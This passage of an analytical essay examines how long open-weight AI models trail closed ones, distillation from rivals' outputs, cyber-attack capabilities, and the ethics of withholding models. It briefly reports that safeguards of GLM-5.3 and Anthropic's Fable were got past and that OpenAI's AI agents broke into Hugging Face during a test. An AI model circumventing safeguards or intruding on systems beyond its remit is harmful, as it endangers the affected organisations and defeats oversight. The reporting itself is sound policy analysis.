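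The developer should test the two versions on new problems, and only after finishing the reinforcement learning, because later training might erase the difference between them. Dividing the difference in scores by the developer's usual rate of improvement would give a rough estimate of the months saved. If the version trained on Claude's answers scored four points higher, and the developer normally gained two points a month, those answers would have saved about two months.

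Training on a stronger model's answers could bring almost no gain. One leading open dataset was built with Alibaba's old QwQ-32B. Lambert reports that researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to improve it with answers from stronger models, and that they don't understand why. He still thinks a good teacher model can save a company "a few months" in a particular field.

Comparing Claude with another teacher matters because Anthropic's rivals have other models to learn from. Comparing it with no teacher would measure the value of distillation in general. If several equally good models are on sale, a company that stops selling access to its own would delay its rivals very little, even if distillation helps them a great deal. Anthropic's decision should have the most effect where Claude is clearly ahead, as Lambert thought it was in February at using tools over many steps. He expected other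 models to catch up within a few months.

### What withholding the weights leaves open

When a developer sells access to a model but withholds its weights, others can't get the model's abilities from the weights, but they can still distill it by training their own model on its answers. Restricting who can use the model limits distillation too, because fewer answers are available to train on.

Restrictions of this kind get bypassed, as Meta's were with LLaMA. If Anthropic's account is correct, its ban on sales to China did not stop the three companies. Lambert suggested that a developer worried about distillation could offer its model only through its own products, but he doubted that any leading company would give up its API. Even then, others could still collect the answers that customers post online. Gudibande and colleagues got most of their data this way, without using OpenAI's API.

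The newsletter Interconnected argues that a complete cut-off would only temporarily set back the Chinese companies that have come to rely on distillation, and that others don't need it. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured how long the setback would last.

Distillation also makes it harder to judge the effect of withholding a model by how quickly a rival matches it. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to build K3, the lag between the two models shows how long Anthropic's lead lasted while it sold access to Claude. The lead might have lasted longer if Anthropic had not sold access at all.

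The same doubt applies to the four months between o1-preview and R1, because OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek's experiment on a Qwen model released before o1 suggests that its method could work without o1's answers, but it doesn't show that R1 would have been as good or ready as soon without them.

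## Measuring how long a lead lasts

By December 2026, at least eight groups had measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and their estimates ranged from two to ten months. People use these figures to argue about how long a developer can keep a capability from becoming widely available. Much of the variation in the estimates comes from the choice of test and small differences in method.

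### Starting and stopping the clock

Most of the measurements use some version of the threshold method. An analyst picks a test and a score, starts a clock on the day a closed model first reaches that score, and stops it on the day an open-weight model does. For a score *s*,

$$\text{lag}(s) = T_{\text{open}}(s) - T_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where each *T* is the earliest date on which a model of that kind scored *s* or better. The analyst repeats this for many scores, usually on several tests, and averages the results.

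OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and reached scores that no earlier model had. DeepSeek's R1 reached some of those scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

An analyst can assign that figure to September 2024, as the time a lead that began that month lasted (the forward-looking reading), or to January 2025, as the age of the lead when R1 ended it (the backward-looking reading).

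Anyone preparing for the spread of a new closed model wants the forward-looking measure, but it isn't available until an open model catches up. Averaging only the leads that have ended makes recent leads look too short. Suppose closed developers release one model in May and another in June, and open models match the first after three months and the second after nine. In October, an analyst could count only the three-month lead. The backward-looking measure avoids this bias, and most published figures use it. But it describes leads that have already ended, which may be a poor guide to those still running.

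Analysts also differ over how to measure the lead when an open model passes several thresholds at once. Suppose closed models first reach 20% in month 0 and 40% in month 4, and no open model reaches either score until one gets 40% in month 9. The lead lasted nine months at 20% and five months at 40%. An analyst who averages the two will report seven months, while one who compares the open model only with the first closed model to match its score will report five.

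### Lags on general tests

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average for 2026 up to then at four months.

For the second estimate, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

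That rule is lenient, because a model can count as having caught up with one that scores higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 153.5. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so Kimi K2.6 might still pass Epoch's test against Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

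The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. Open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) is the latest measurement. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open model, it counts the days from when the public could first use a closed model with an equal or better score to when the open model's weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 64 days behind.

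By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag is always shortest on release day. If it starts at *L* days and the next improvement takes *n* days to arrive, the average over that period is

$$L + \frac{n}{2}$$

That gives 78.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro's first 29 days. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time, unlike Raschka's release-day figures, so it would be longer even if both used the same scores.

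Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. If no Chinese developer had published weights and Ergo had been the best model left, the public's lag would have been almost twice as long. The lag therefore depends on whether a few companies are willing to publish weights, as well as on what they can build.

By coincidence, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) had forecast in June that the lag would reach zero around that day, 3 December. It extended a straight line through the lags on one index. The post was partly a joke about such extrapolations, but it also cautioned that a single test gives an incomplete picture and repeated the analysis with 18 tests.

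In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis made a more serious case that the lag is shrinking. They think no single set of tests can cover several years, because developers soon master each one, so they chose different tests for three periods. They then timed how long open models took to catch the closed model that began each period. Open models caught GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after more than a year. They caught o1 after 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers concluded that the time halves with each period.

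The pattern comes from only three cases and depends on the choice of models. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to catch up with it. In the first period, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after about seven and a half months. If GPT-4o replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 replaces Opus 4.5, the leads are 7.5, 8.5 and 6 months, and they no longer halve.

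Another comparison from 2026 applied the threshold method to 17 tests and measured about 110 lags. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

Few of those 17 tests had been run on every important model, so the first model recorded as passing a threshold was not always the first capable of passing it. The analysts asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which lags were plausible and sometimes overruled it, always to include a lag it had rejected. Some of the older scores came from the models' developers.

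The lag is longer on some other tests and for some users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It estimates that people who want to run a model on a home computer's graphics chip wait up to a year for frontier performance.

### Lags on cyber tests

Several groups have measured the lag in cyberattack skills separately, because an open-weight model that can break into computers is hard to control. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated the lag at four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

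The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a software flaw. AISI gave every model five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. In one, an attack on a company with about 20 machines takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it couldn't follow a long plan through. CAISI, the American government's AI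 testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but rated it well below the best closed American models.

AISI calls the interval a preparation time because defenders can use the closed models before attackers can download equally capable ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate, which is based on past models, does not predict how soon open models will match them.

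Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated how long a human expert would need for the hardest offensive cyber tasks that a model completes half the time, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. By this measure, open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. Since 2024 the length of those tasks had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as closed ones could.

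*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports the result of a version of Epoch's index that uses only cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models by then scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the two-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 may mean little.

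The lag may not have grown since AISI's measurement. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, eight weeks before Epoch published its comparison. If Zhipu had published the weights by then, the same score would have meant a lag of about five months at most on release day.

Anthropic's estimate of the lead is shorter than Epoch's. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had a reason to stress the danger of its rival's model. But the estimates differ mainly because Anthropic used a different threshold: whether a model could build a complete, working attack by itself, which GLM-5.3 could. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview,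 so by that standard the lead had lasted six months and was not over. Defenders may find Anthropic's threshold more useful, since an attacker doesn't need a model as capable as Mythos Preview to do serious damage.

### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because several groups tested it soon after its release. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared its general score with those of older closed models.

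| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it caught | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Coding, research and office tasks, from Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The model and its release date are the same in every row, so the differences come from the tests and the rules for counting. Open models may be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. The six-month figure is also longer because Cloutier and colleagues timed how long it took to catch up with one chosen model, GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 beat that model and may also have matched a newer one, which would make the lag shorter.

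Tests with public questions probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on test questions that have leaked into its data, as seems to have happened with Alibaba's Qwen models and MATH-500, or on large numbers of similar tasks. This shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more than closed ones. Epoch thinks they probably do, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

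Faulty hosting could produce the same pattern. People who run private tests don't want a model's developer to see their questions, so they often rent an open model from another company that promises to keep no records. If that company has set the model up badly, the model scores lower, and this happens mostly on private tests. Some private tests have also favoured closed models. For example, OpenAI had access to questions from the mathematics test FrontierMath. The public lag of four to six months is probably too short, but for these reasons the private lag of eight to ten may be too long.

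The lag on practical work may be closer to the private figure, or longer. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose, partly because of the software Anthropic supplies with Fable 5.

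The amount of computing allowed in a test can matter more than the lag itself. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. At the rate of progress since 2024, that improvement is worth

$$5.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but tokens from open models were cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker with a fixed budget could run GLM-5.2 for longer, which would shorten the effective lag.

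How long o1's lead lasted depends on what counts as matching it. R1 reached some of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, and Raschka's index gives the same interval. But R1 was 12.1 points behind on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for that period, which included questions written by specialists in obscure subjects. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, when it released the improved R1-0528. People who wanted a downloadable model for school competition mathematics therefore had one by January 2025, while those who needed the wider range of knowledge waited about twice as long.

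All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became public, although its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, and they estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days from the end of Mythos's training to the release of Fable 5. If a closed developer took 114 days to release a finished model, and an open developer took 30 days to publish its own and did so 120 days after the closed release, the two developers finished their models 204 days apart. The 204-day gap better measures how far ahead the closed developer was, but the 120-day gap is what matters to people waiting for open weights.

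The groups also disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI's figures for the lag in cyber skills fell between 2025 and 2026, while the lag on the 17 general tests rose. These measures cover different skills, and any trend that starts in January 2025 begins when R1 had brought open models unusually close. The lag can also change because the leading developers speed up or slow down. Open models caught up with GPT-4o partly because OpenAI had spent much of 2024 making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more capable.

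### The same lag with and without influence

A lag is a fair estimate of how much longer people waited for downloadable weights because a closed developer withheld its own. It doesn't show whether the closed model's release affected when the open one came out, so a developer deciding whether to launch a model at all can't use it to estimate the time shift, the number of months the decision would gain or lose.

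A chart of release dates can't show why open models trail closed ones. If open models always arrived four months later, open developers might be waiting for each closed release, then studying it and training on its answers, which takes four months. Or they might be ignoring closed models and running four months behind because they have less money and computing power.

The dates would come apart only if a closed developer changed its plans. In this invented example it postpones its release by three months.

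| | Closed release | Open release if it depends on the closed one | Open release if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Closed developer waits | Month 3 | Month 7 | Month 4 |

After the postponement, the lag is still four months if the open developer depends on the closed one, but only one month if it doesn't. A lag that stays constant while closed developers speed up and slow down is therefore a sign that they influence open developers, though it is easy to mistake for a sign that nobody's decisions matter.

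Cloutier and colleagues believe that after a closed company jumps ahead, its rivals work out what it did, copy the important parts and distill its model. That is plausible, but their scores and dates would also fit rivals who were working through the same ideas independently, a few months later and on a smaller budget.

Project start dates would help to separate the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. Anson Ho thought that training a model with a new method might take about three months. If so, Moonshot started on Kimi K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 was available, although it could still have used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stages of training. But companies rarely publish start dates. Outsiders know that DeepMind began its larger language models before the GPT-3 paper mainly because Geoffrey Irving told Ben Cottier.

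Citations and reused code can prove that one project drew on another. The OpenGPT-2 students adapted Grover's code, and the RedPajama team followed LLaMA's list of training data. Neither fact shows how much longer the work would have taken without that earlier work. A missing citation is even less informative, because a company that had secretly trained on a rival model's answers would not mention it.

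Staff can describe influences that don't show up in code, such as the "organizational push" that Irving thought GPT-3 gave DeepMind. But they may have reasons to play down a rival's help, and even honest engineers may not know what their managers would have approved without the rival's success. Plans and budget requests written before the rival's release would be better evidence than staff's memories of them.

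Cancelled and delayed releases come closest to an experiment, if the reason for them had nothing to do with competitors' progress. Mythos Preview is a partial example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, so rivals could learn that such a model was possible without being able to buy many of its answers. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August and came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. But Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale in June, so Zhipu may have had up to about two and a half months to train on its answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether Zhipu could have come that close without an Anthropic model's answers.

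Restrictions on Chinese developers may provide another test. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases because the United States had made it harder to rent advanced chips in Asia. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation in October. The article suggested that the two changes could stretch the lag to nine months, up from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six.

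If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it, because both came within a few weeks of each other. DeepSeek could be a useful comparison. It is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, so the rental rules should affect it less than they affect Zhipu. If DeepSeek falls behind just as quickly, the loss of American models' answers becomes a more likely cause, although the change of chips could also slow DeepSeek down.

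## If others will release it anyway, does withholding matter?

People often treat a short lag as proof that withholding a model is pointless. By June 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected defenders for more than two months. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the debate irrelevant. He took a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer thought anyone could keep such skills from people who would misuse them. The students who released OpenGPT-2 reasoned similarly in 2019, when they called their effort "not unique".

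The full argument has six premises.

1. Other developers can build an equally good model.
2. At least one of them will release it.
3. They will do so soon.
4. Their model will be as good, and the same people will be able to use it.
5. The months in between are worth little.
6. The first developer's choice has no effect on what the others do.

If all six premises are true, withholding achieves nothing. But the premises about rivals' ability and willingness show only that withholding can't work for ever, and the developers who withheld these models didn't claim it could. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that others could reproduce the model, and Anthropic wrote in April that skills like Mythos Preview's would soon spread.

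### Whether rivals can, and whether they will

The cases support the claim that somebody else can build a withheld model. Rivals copied or matched GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1, although only well-funded groups could do this for GPT-3.

Their willingness to release is less certain. DeepMind, Google and AI21 all matched GPT-3 but kept their weights private, which is the main reason the public waited so long. In 2026 the public depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, and even they hesitate. Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks of security checks and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Critics doubted these limits would survive once people could download and alter the model.

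Replication has taken anywhere from four months for o1 to more than two years for GPT-3, and well-informed people misjudge how long it will take. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Anthropic also expected many companies to build models like Mythos within six to 12 months. It later judged that a Chinese open-weight model had reached comparable skills in under five months.

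Uren made the opposite mistake when he called the debate moot. Some weeks later, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks. That meant defenders still had part of the summer to prepare.

### As good for whom?

A rival can match one part of a model's ability months before it matches the rest. Semgrep, Dennison's company, had just tested how well models detect a common flaw that lets website users see data they shouldn't. On a score that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, the open model GLM-5.2 got 39% and the best Claude model tested got 37%. Semgrep called its post "We have Mythos at home", but Dennison told SC Media that detection was never what made Mythos special.

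A weaker model can be more useful to some people than a stronger one if it refuses less. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Although GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on ability, an attacker got much more from it than from Claude Opus 4.7, while a programmer looking for bugs could use either model.

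An open release can therefore cause harm even when an equally capable closed model is already on general sale. A developer who sells guarded access but withholds the weights also withholds different things from different people.

### Why Leahy did not publish his copy of GPT-2

In the GPT-2 episode, each developer's decision to release or withhold a model made it easier for the next to do the same. AI21 and Hugging Face held models back partly because OpenAI had held back GPT-2. Zellers's team released the largest Grover model because similar models were already public.

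Leahy eventually withheld his copy for this reason, a week after publishing a long defence of his plan to release it. OpenAI's staff had talked to him for an hour without convincing him, and he still stood by most of what he had written. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong forum discussion named after Leahy's announcement, quotes his explanation at length.

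Leahy now thought that GPT-2 mattered less than the example he would set. He believed someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that developers would need an accepted habit of caution before then. Researchers already had strong reasons to hurry, because careers and market share can depend on publishing first. He wanted delays for extra testing to become normal, and researchers to respect each other's safety concerns even when those turned out to be wrong. Otherwise he expected "a race to the bottom in terms of safety precautions".

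If Leahy was right, most of the value of withholding GPT-2 came from its effect on later decisions about other models, which the months of delay to GPT-2 don't measure. But there is little evidence that he strengthened the norm. The Brown students released OpenGPT-2 ten weeks later, and Leahy later joined EleutherAI's attempt to build an open GPT-3.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that Leahy's decision to withhold his model was purely symbolic, since the model was worse than the smallest GPT-2. Leahy had agreed elsewhere that it was symbolic, but he argued in his *Addendum* that even a poor model would have had some effect and that publishing it would have undermined his message. Still, it is easy to hold back a model that hardly anyone would want, so his restraint doesn't tell us much about what a company would do with a valuable one.

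Withholding a model can also provoke others to release one. OpenAI's secrecy made GPT-2 more attractive to copy, and in 2026 Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Withholding can therefore either discourage or encourage other releases, and a developer has to guess which effect will be larger.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would take it if he refused.

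In another example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. Some feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though the share is too small to notice.

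The stolen beans resemble a series of open releases in which each model is only slightly better than the last. The weapons scientist is closer to a developer whose rival is about to publish. Dividing up the harm doesn't settle the scientist's case, because his refusal protects nobody if his replacement is certain, immediate and equally skilled. In practice, a replacement may be less able or start later, so the quality and timing of a rival's model matter.

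In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of the same thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

He also discussed two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died. Parfit's solution was to look for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is both shooters.

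The developer and the hypothetical rival C could each delay access by at most a month alone, but together they could delay it by nine. On Parfit's view, both are responsible for any harm people do with the model during those nine months, even though each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have achieved almost nothing.

We can use Parfit's principle to assign blame, but that doesn't change when a model is released. Every developer in this position can say that others will release the model anyway, and if all of them act on that excuse, they cause an early release that they could have prevented together. To gain the full nine months, they need a law, an agreement, or the kind of norm Leahy hoped for.

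### The most optimistic developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related difficulty in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people all want to do good, and any one of them can take a certain action alone. Each estimates, with some error, how much good the action would do. Because one person is enough, whether the action is taken depends on the highest estimate.

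Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* developers has a probability *q* of mistakenly believing the opposite. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 10%, the chance is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten, assuming their mistakes are independent. Developers read much of the same research, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower both figures.

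The curse makes it more likely that somebody will release the model anyway, and it also gives each developer a reason to distrust its own optimism. If nine others could have released an equally good model and chose not to, the tenth should consider whether they noticed something it missed. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this situation give weight to what the whole group would decide, instead of acting on their own estimate.

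*The Hacker Learns to Trust* credits Leahy with escaping the unilateralist's curse because he published 11,000 words of reasoning and invited objections before acting. But Leahy reported that many respondents, perhaps a majority, fully supported release. He might have released the model if he had counted votes, so someone who wants to defer to a group must first decide whose opinions count.

Companies also withhold models for commercial reasons. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's reasoning, so a rival that withholds a model doesn't necessarily think releasing it would be dangerous.

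### What people lose while they wait

Most people who have to wait for a withheld model don't plan to misuse it. AISI points out that they can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it without worrying that its provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Users may also save money. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that some models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks, though people doing routine work rarely need the most dangerous model available.

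Researchers debated a version of this question in The Gradient in 2019. *OpenAI*, an essay addressed to the company, accepted that access to some dangerous technologies should be restricted, but argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and harmful to research. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that people in AI were too quick to assume that access is good in itself.

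Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. Vanya Cohen complained that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on detecting its output. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters this was overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

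Restricted access also tends to favour large organizations. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some of the biggest technology companies first. Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Search Engine Journal's *AI Is Changing Website Security. Here’s What SEO Teams Should Know* reports that more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, later signed an open letter calling for defensive AI to reach hospitals, water utilities and local governments. The signatories asked AI companies for responsible access and funding. Companies can provide both without publishing weights, so the letter is a stronger argument for giving more defenders access than for open release.

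Another worry is who controls access. On 12 June 2026, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to follow and withdrew both models from everyone. The government later lifted the order. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that officials could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies. Nobody can cut off a user who has already downloaded the weights, and people who distrust governments or large AI companies see that as an advantage.

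### The marginal-risk framework and its critics

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess the danger of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models create a risk to go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how serious the threat already is without open models.
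3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to show how much risk open models added overall. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. That judgement is out of date because the models of early 2024 were far weaker than GLM-5.3, but the method would still work for newer models.

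Later critics have focused on the choice of baseline. Comparing each model only with the previous one misses the cumulative risk that OpenAI warned about in its study of gpt-oss. Glover's bandits could have used the same kind of comparison to defend taking each bean, because the plate had looked almost the same a moment earlier.

Papadatos raises a different problem, that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". GLM-5.2 adds little risk if an assessor counts every closed model as an existing alternative, because better models were already on sale, but it adds much more if only models that would help an attacker count.

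### What a delay is worth

To judge whether the months between matter, we can compare what people do with them against what others lose:

$$\text{value of withholding} = d \times p - B$$

Here *d* is the number of months that withholding delays access, *p* is the average value of a month of preparation, and *B* is the total benefit people forgo during the delay.

Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in widely used software and lends it only to defenders. The defenders fix the worst flaws first, so each month of work brings less benefit than the one before. Withholding the model deprives everyone else of benefits worth 5 points a month, an invented figure.

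| Month | Value of that month's preparation | Benefits forgone | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | +8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | +9 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | +8 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | +5 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The best time to release is after three months. Waiting six months is no better than releasing the model immediately, and waiting seven is worse. At seven months, *d* × *p* in the formula is 30 and *B* is 35.

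In this example, if a rival will publish an equally good model at the end of month 2, withholding until then is worth 8 points. If the rival won't publish until month 9, withholding until then is worth −15 points. An early rival therefore limits the harm of withholding as well as the benefits, because the public doesn't have to wait long. People who call withholding pointless because others are close behind usually mention only the lost benefits of preparation.

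These totals depend on someone using the time to prepare. If the developer had withheld the model from defenders too, preparation would have been worth little from the start, and each month of withholding would have lowered the total by nearly 5 points.

The formula also leaves out that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to publish them. Waiting therefore has some value when a developer can't tell whether another month would help or harm, because they can reassess later, although it is easy to keep delaying for the same reason.

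### Mythos Preview after April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after the model had found flaws in every major operating system. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, said it could find tens of thousands more (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). The previous model, Opus 4.6, which was on public sale, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

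Anthropic limited access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, which included its launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the terms, which included $100 million in free use, $4 million in donations and a promise to report on progress after 90 days.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it was choosing between limited and general sale. In June it began selling Fable 5. CNA describes Fable 5 as the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with added cybersecurity safeguards. Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. Attackers who wanted one without effective safeguards had to wait for another company to publish weights.

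Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, around the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's guarded models.

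Whether an open-weight model has reached Mythos Preview's level therefore depends on the skill. GLM-5.3 is about as good at producing working attacks, at least in that test, but it was still behind on the broader index that Barry used in October. Zhipu itself reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into attacks, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%.

Mythos Preview may also have been less exceptional than Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. If so, Anthropic's restriction delayed access to those skills less than it seemed to. But OpenAI could still monitor how people used GPT-5.5, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

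### What defenders did with the time

According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in a few months. But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

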